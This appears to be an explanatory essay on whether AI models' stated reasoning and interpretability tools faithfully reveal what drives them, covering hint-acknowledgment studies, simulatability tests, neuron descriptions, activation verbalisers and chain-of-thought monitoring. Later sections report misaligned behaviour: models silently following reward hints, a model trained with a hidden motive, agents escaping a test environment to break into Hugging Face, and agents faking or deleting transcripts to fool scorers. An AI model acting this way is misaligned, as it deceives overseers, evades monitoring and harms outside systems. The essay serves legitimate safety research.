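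*Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 models, including newer ones, and DeepSeek-R1's average acknowledgment rate across five kinds of hint was 67%. Published rates for this model are therefore 39%, 59% and 67%. The kind of hint explains at least some of this variation, because DeepSeek-R1's rates in that experiment ranged from 31% to 88%. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 96% of hints about how a grader would score the answer but only 24% of hints that invited it to agree with somebody's opinion. *Lie to Me* suggests that hints about graders and hints involving unethical information are so explicit that a model can't easily explain them away. Models acknowledged pressure to be consistent least often, at 34% on average.

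The rate also depends on how the results are averaged. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest rate of the 12 models, at 74.6% when each kind of hint counted equally. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) gives the top of the range as 89.9%, apparently because that figure counts each changed answer equally, so hints that changed more answers have more weight.

Chance can distort the rates too. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 100 questions and acknowledges the hint on 60 of them. Its answers may vary a little between attempts, so it might have switched on 15 of the other 40 without the hint. Its true rate would then be 60 out of 85, or 71%, because the hint didn't cause those 15 switches. Scorers also have to decide what counts as an acknowledgement, such as when a model writes "The professor says D, but I'll work it out myself" and then arrives at D.

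These experiments show that stated reasoning often leaves out something that changed the answer, but they don't show that the written steps were irrelevant. To test whether a written step matters, researchers can alter it and measure how much the model's preference for its answer shifts. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes a study in which such changes stopped having any effect 70% to 85% of the way through the chain of reasoning. What the model wrote after that point didn't help produce the answer, though it may have justified it.

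### Predicting the next answer

The hint test covers only influences that researchers thought to plant. A more general test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. This is Woodward's what-if test applied to the model. Suppose that, according to its explanation, a judge model gave credit for the reason and not the terminology. Its mark should then stay the same when someone replaces "standard error" with an everyday phrase that means the same thing.

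Chen and colleagues proposed a test of this kind in 2023 and called it counterfactual simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out a version with a built-in comparison. Let *x* be the original input, *y* the model's answer, *e* its explanation and *x′* the altered input. A predictor, who may be a person or another model, guesses the model's answer to *x′* twice:

first guess = P(*x*, *y*, *x′*)

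second guess = P(*x*, *y*, *e*, *x′*).

The researchers then run the model on *x′* and compare its real answer with both guesses. The explanation's value is the difference in accuracy:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

If predictors are correct on 78 of 100 altered inputs without the explanations and on 80 after reading them, the explanations added almost nothing. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same two-phase design, with both human users and judge models as predictors.

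Results so far conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) concludes that models' explanations of themselves help others predict their behaviour. In its tests on Qwen3-32B, the improvement in prediction shrank as the original question was changed more, as one would expect if an explanation describes how the model decided one case and similar ones but doesn't give a general rule.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations from a small Qwen model and a very large one, focusing on unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Five predictors, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, did no better with the explanations than without them. The researchers then trained the Qwen models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones worse, because they contained confident, specific claims about what would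 change the answer, and many of those claims were wrong. The weak predictors were less accurate to begin with, so believing the wrong claims did them less harm.

Both findings may be right. A model may explain a routine choice between options fairly well but explain its strange behavior poorly. Unfortunately, people are most likely to ask for an explanation when the behavior is strange.

Better prediction doesn't prove faithfulness either. An explanation may teach the predictor something about the subject, which would help with the altered question no matter which model wrote the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore also gave predictors explanations by other models. Only the extra help from the model's own explanation is evidence that the model has information about itself. An explanation can also predict well because it names something that is correlated with the real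 cause. "I mark down short answers" will predict a judge's marks if short answers usually lack reasons, even if the judge never responds to length. To separate the effect of length from the effect of missing reasons, a researcher has to shorten an answer while keeping its reasons.

Developers can turn the test into a training method. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), the prompt tells the model that a simulator will read its reasoning and try to predict its answer to a slightly different question, and asks it to include everything that could matter for that prediction. When rubric training used pairs of questions that differed in one fact, the aim was better advice. With this method, a model can do well even if its advice is bad, as long as a reader can predict that advice from its reasoning.

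### Predicting when a neuron will be active

Prediction can also test explanations of a model's parts. A language model represents each token of text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates in layer after layer. A neuron contributes one of these numbers, and researchers call it active when the number is high. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the work of describing neurons:

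1. Show a language model passages in which a neuron was active, with its level of activity on each token. The model writes a short description, such as "words for family members".
2. Give a model only that description and have it predict the neuron's activity on each token of a set of passages.
3. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and the real activity.

If the description "words for family members" is right, the predictions should be high for "aunt" and low for "table". The person or model making the predictions doesn't need to find the description convincing, so it gets no credit for good phrasing alone.

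A simpler version of the test checks only whether the neuron is active. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested 100 neurons from each of several small models this way. GPT-4o-mini read a description of each neuron, then sorted 20 new passages into the ten that activated it and the ten that didn't, so guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy was 56.5% for neurons in an ordinary model, barely better than guessing, and 86.6% for neurons in a model designed so that few are active at once.

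The choice of passages affects the score. Researchers usually include passages that activate a neuron most strongly, where its pattern is clearest. When *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used only randomly chosen passages, scores fell significantly. A neuron that responds most strongly to "aunt" and "uncle" may also respond weakly to hundreds of unrelated words, which a description based on its strongest responses will miss.

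### The random-network control

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked whether a high score means that researchers have found something the model learned. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a model's activations using thousands of new units, only a few of which are active at a time. These units are often easier to describe than the model's own neurons.

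Researchers took Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their learned weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. The randomised models keep the structure of a language model but have learned nothing and are useless at predicting text. The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on both the original and randomised models, sampled 100 units from each, had a Llama model describe the units, and scored the descriptions.

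In the larger models, descriptions of the randomised networks scored about as well as descriptions of the trained ones. In another control, the researchers fed the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token, and scores fell to near chance, so the scoring method doesn't give every description a high score. Trained and randomised networks score alike in many settings, but not all. In the smallest models, descriptions of the trained networks scored higher, and a 2023 study of one-layer models also found a clear difference.

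The likely explanation is that many units respond to a single word. If a unit is active whenever the text contains "Tuesday", the description "the word Tuesday" will predict its activity almost perfectly. But even a random network passes on enough of its input for a sparse autoencoder to find such a unit. In the trained models, units in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as they should if they represent more abstract ideas, while in the randomised models they still responded to only one or a few.

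The descriptions of the random networks were accurate about when each unit would be active, but the units had nothing to do with any learned skill. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely run the same test on a randomised network and measure how abstract the units are. Their criticism concerns average scores, and they accept that some units in trained models clearly come from learning.

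### Turning activations into text

Describing units one at a time leaves researchers with thousands of descriptions to piece together. Newer tools translate a whole activation into a few sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, built at Anthropic from three copies of the same language model. The target is the model researchers want to understand, and it doesn't change. The verbaliser reads one of the target's activations and writes a text. The reconstructor tries to recreate the activation from that text alone.

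Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the researchers couldn't train the verbaliser on right answers. They began by training it on summaries that another Claude model had written of the text leading up to each activation. After that they rewarded it when the reconstructor came close to the original. If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* the reconstructed one, the score is

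1 − (average squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*) / (average squared distance between *h* and the mean activation).

A reconstructor that always guessed the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The first stage of training brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the second raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The text could get a high score without being true or even readable. The verbaliser and reconstructor could have developed a private code in which, for example, the order of the bullet points carried information that no human reader would notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the points, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The score dropped only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

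In one demonstration, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The verbaliser's text mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line, which suggests that the model had already planned its rhyme. But the text also included "Wearing my white jacket", a phrase that was not in the prompt.

Such inventions are common, though usually near the right subject. Given a passage on Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that appeared at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. A reader can check these claims against the prompt but has nothing similar for checking a claim such as "the model suspects a trick", though both kinds sound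 equally confident.

Researchers disagree about whether training makes false claims in these explanations more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, the explanations became more useful for predicting behaviour but also contained more unsupported detail. It proposes changing the reward so that an explanation has to indicate the whole range of activations it might describe instead of a single best guess. This limited the growth in unsupported detail without losing the gain in usefulness. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by making other changes to the method. They also tested whether the tool can reveal that a hint misled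 a model or that a model silently made something up. Results on every test improved early in training, but some got worse again after long training.

### Does the text say more than the input?

An activation contains much information about the text the model has just read. A verbaliser could recover that text and generate a sensible account from it, using none of the target model's reasoning. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two earlier tools, Patchscopes and LIT, for this problem in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*

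They started with a standard test in which the tool reads an activation and answers a factual question, such as what currency a country uses. LIT got 64% right on average with a Llama model, and Patchscopes got 38%. The same Llama model also got 64% when they gave it the original text and the question but no activations. A tool can therefore do well on this test without revealing anything about the target.

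For a better test, Li and colleagues invented people with made-up favourite foods, sports and so on, and taught these facts to only some of the models. If the tool really reads the target's knowledge, it should succeed when the target knows about the people and fail when it doesn't. These are its average scores over six questions:

| Who had learned about the invented people | Patchscopes | LIT |
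| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the target | 0% | 0% |
| Both the target and the verbaliser | 35% | 24% |
| Only the verbaliser | 37% | 27% |

The tools did just as well when the target lacked the relevant knowledge, so their answers seem to have come from the verbaliser's own knowledge. Luck can't explain why the target's knowledge made no difference, although some of the correct answers in the lower two rows were probably lucky, because those questions had at most ten possible answers each and Patchscopes allows several tries. The top row came from a version with more possible answers.

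Li and colleagues used models with 8 billion parameters, and their results may not apply to the newer natural language autoencoders. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a model with access to the full input would probably score well on most of their own tests too. Their better evidence comes from changing the text and seeing what the target model does.

In one such experiment, the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the verbaliser's text did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in that text, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference between them to the target's activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Since the edit didn't mention odd numbers, the text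 had evidently captured something that influenced the model's choice. The same method changed the rabbit to a mouse about half the time. Both effects were fragile, and the reward experiment doesn't seem to work on the public version of the model.

Another check is to compare the verbaliser's text with the results of a different method. When a faulty calculator tool returned 492 instead of 491 for a sum, Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Someone reading its reply would have assumed the number came from the tool. The verbaliser's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate analysis of which internal units influenced the reply supported this.

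### Looking for what a model doesn't say

Anthropic mainly wants such tools for finding things that a model represents but doesn't write down. For example, a model may suspect that it is being tested, which could make it behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the texts showed signs of this suspicion in 16% of cases in a test of destructive behaviour while coding, although the model never expressed it. The figure was 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and below 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

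No one can directly observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked that the measure moved in the right direction. It fell, or at least didn't rise, when they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. It also rose when they pushed the model's activations towards the idea of being tested, and fell when they pushed them away from it. That makes the measure useful for comparing tests, but 26% doesn't mean the model was suspicious exactly 26% of the time. On one test the tool detected less suspicion than the model openly expressed, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long reply.

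They also had AI agents investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its developers had trained it on documents about a fictitious study of the biases of reward models, then taught it to exploit those biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. An investigator succeeded if it discovered the motive behind this behaviour. When investigators had no access to the training data, those with the new tool succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for those without it.

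The verbaliser's texts sometimes named the fictitious study, although its own training data didn't include it. The name could have come from the target's internal activity. But it could also have come from the verbaliser, as in the experiments with invented people, because the researchers had made the verbaliser from a copy of the target that had already learned about the study. This hardly matters to an investigator, because the copy contains only information the target also had. It does matter for the claim that information about the study was active in the target when it added the chocolate.

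*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that interpretability should explain what an internal state means in a way that people can verify. By that standard, "planning to rhyme with rabbit" describes what an activation is about but doesn't explain how the model arrived at the plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their method doesn't reveal the procedure a model follows. The autoencoders are also slow, generating about 500 tokens per activation.

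Anthropic nevertheless uses such tools. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that translating activations into text was proving tractable and that these methods were becoming the basis of the company's monitors for models in use. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That position is reasonable, because the methods invent details but can point investigators to something they can confirm. For example, when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English messages in Russian, the texts repeatedly suggested that the user's real first language was Russian, so researchers looked for, and found, training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the reply.

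### Why imperfect reasoning is still worth reading

For now, what models write is the easiest thing to monitor. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. This is a lower standard than faithfulness, because a monitor with enough warning can stop the agent or call a person without a complete account of why the agent did something.

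Stated reasoning can give that warning even if it often leaves things out. If a model writes "I'll use this password to get into the other company's server", a monitor has good reason to intervene, though the absence of such a statement is much less informative. A long task also gives an agent many chances to reveal a plan. If each of 30 steps had an independent 10% chance of revealing it, a monitor that read them all would have a 96% chance of seeing the plan at least once. The chances won't be independent if the model consistently avoids mentioning the plan, so the real figure could be far lower.

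In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI as reporting that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The system wasn't running at the time. This is OpenAI's own judgement of what would have happened, but it suggests that the agents had written down enough to reveal what they were doing.

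Henry also points out that agents may tamper with the transcripts investigators rely on. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had about 1,300 transcripts. The agents believed that a scorer would read these and had looked into ways to fake, edit or delete them. METR found successful small-scale faking in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out that it had missed better attempts. A monitor that reads reasoning as the agent writes it, and stores a copy where the agent can't reach it, would prevent later editing, but the agent could still write misleading reasoning to begin with.

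Written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers could accidentally speed up this decline if they penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, since the model may stop mentioning cheating without actually stopping.
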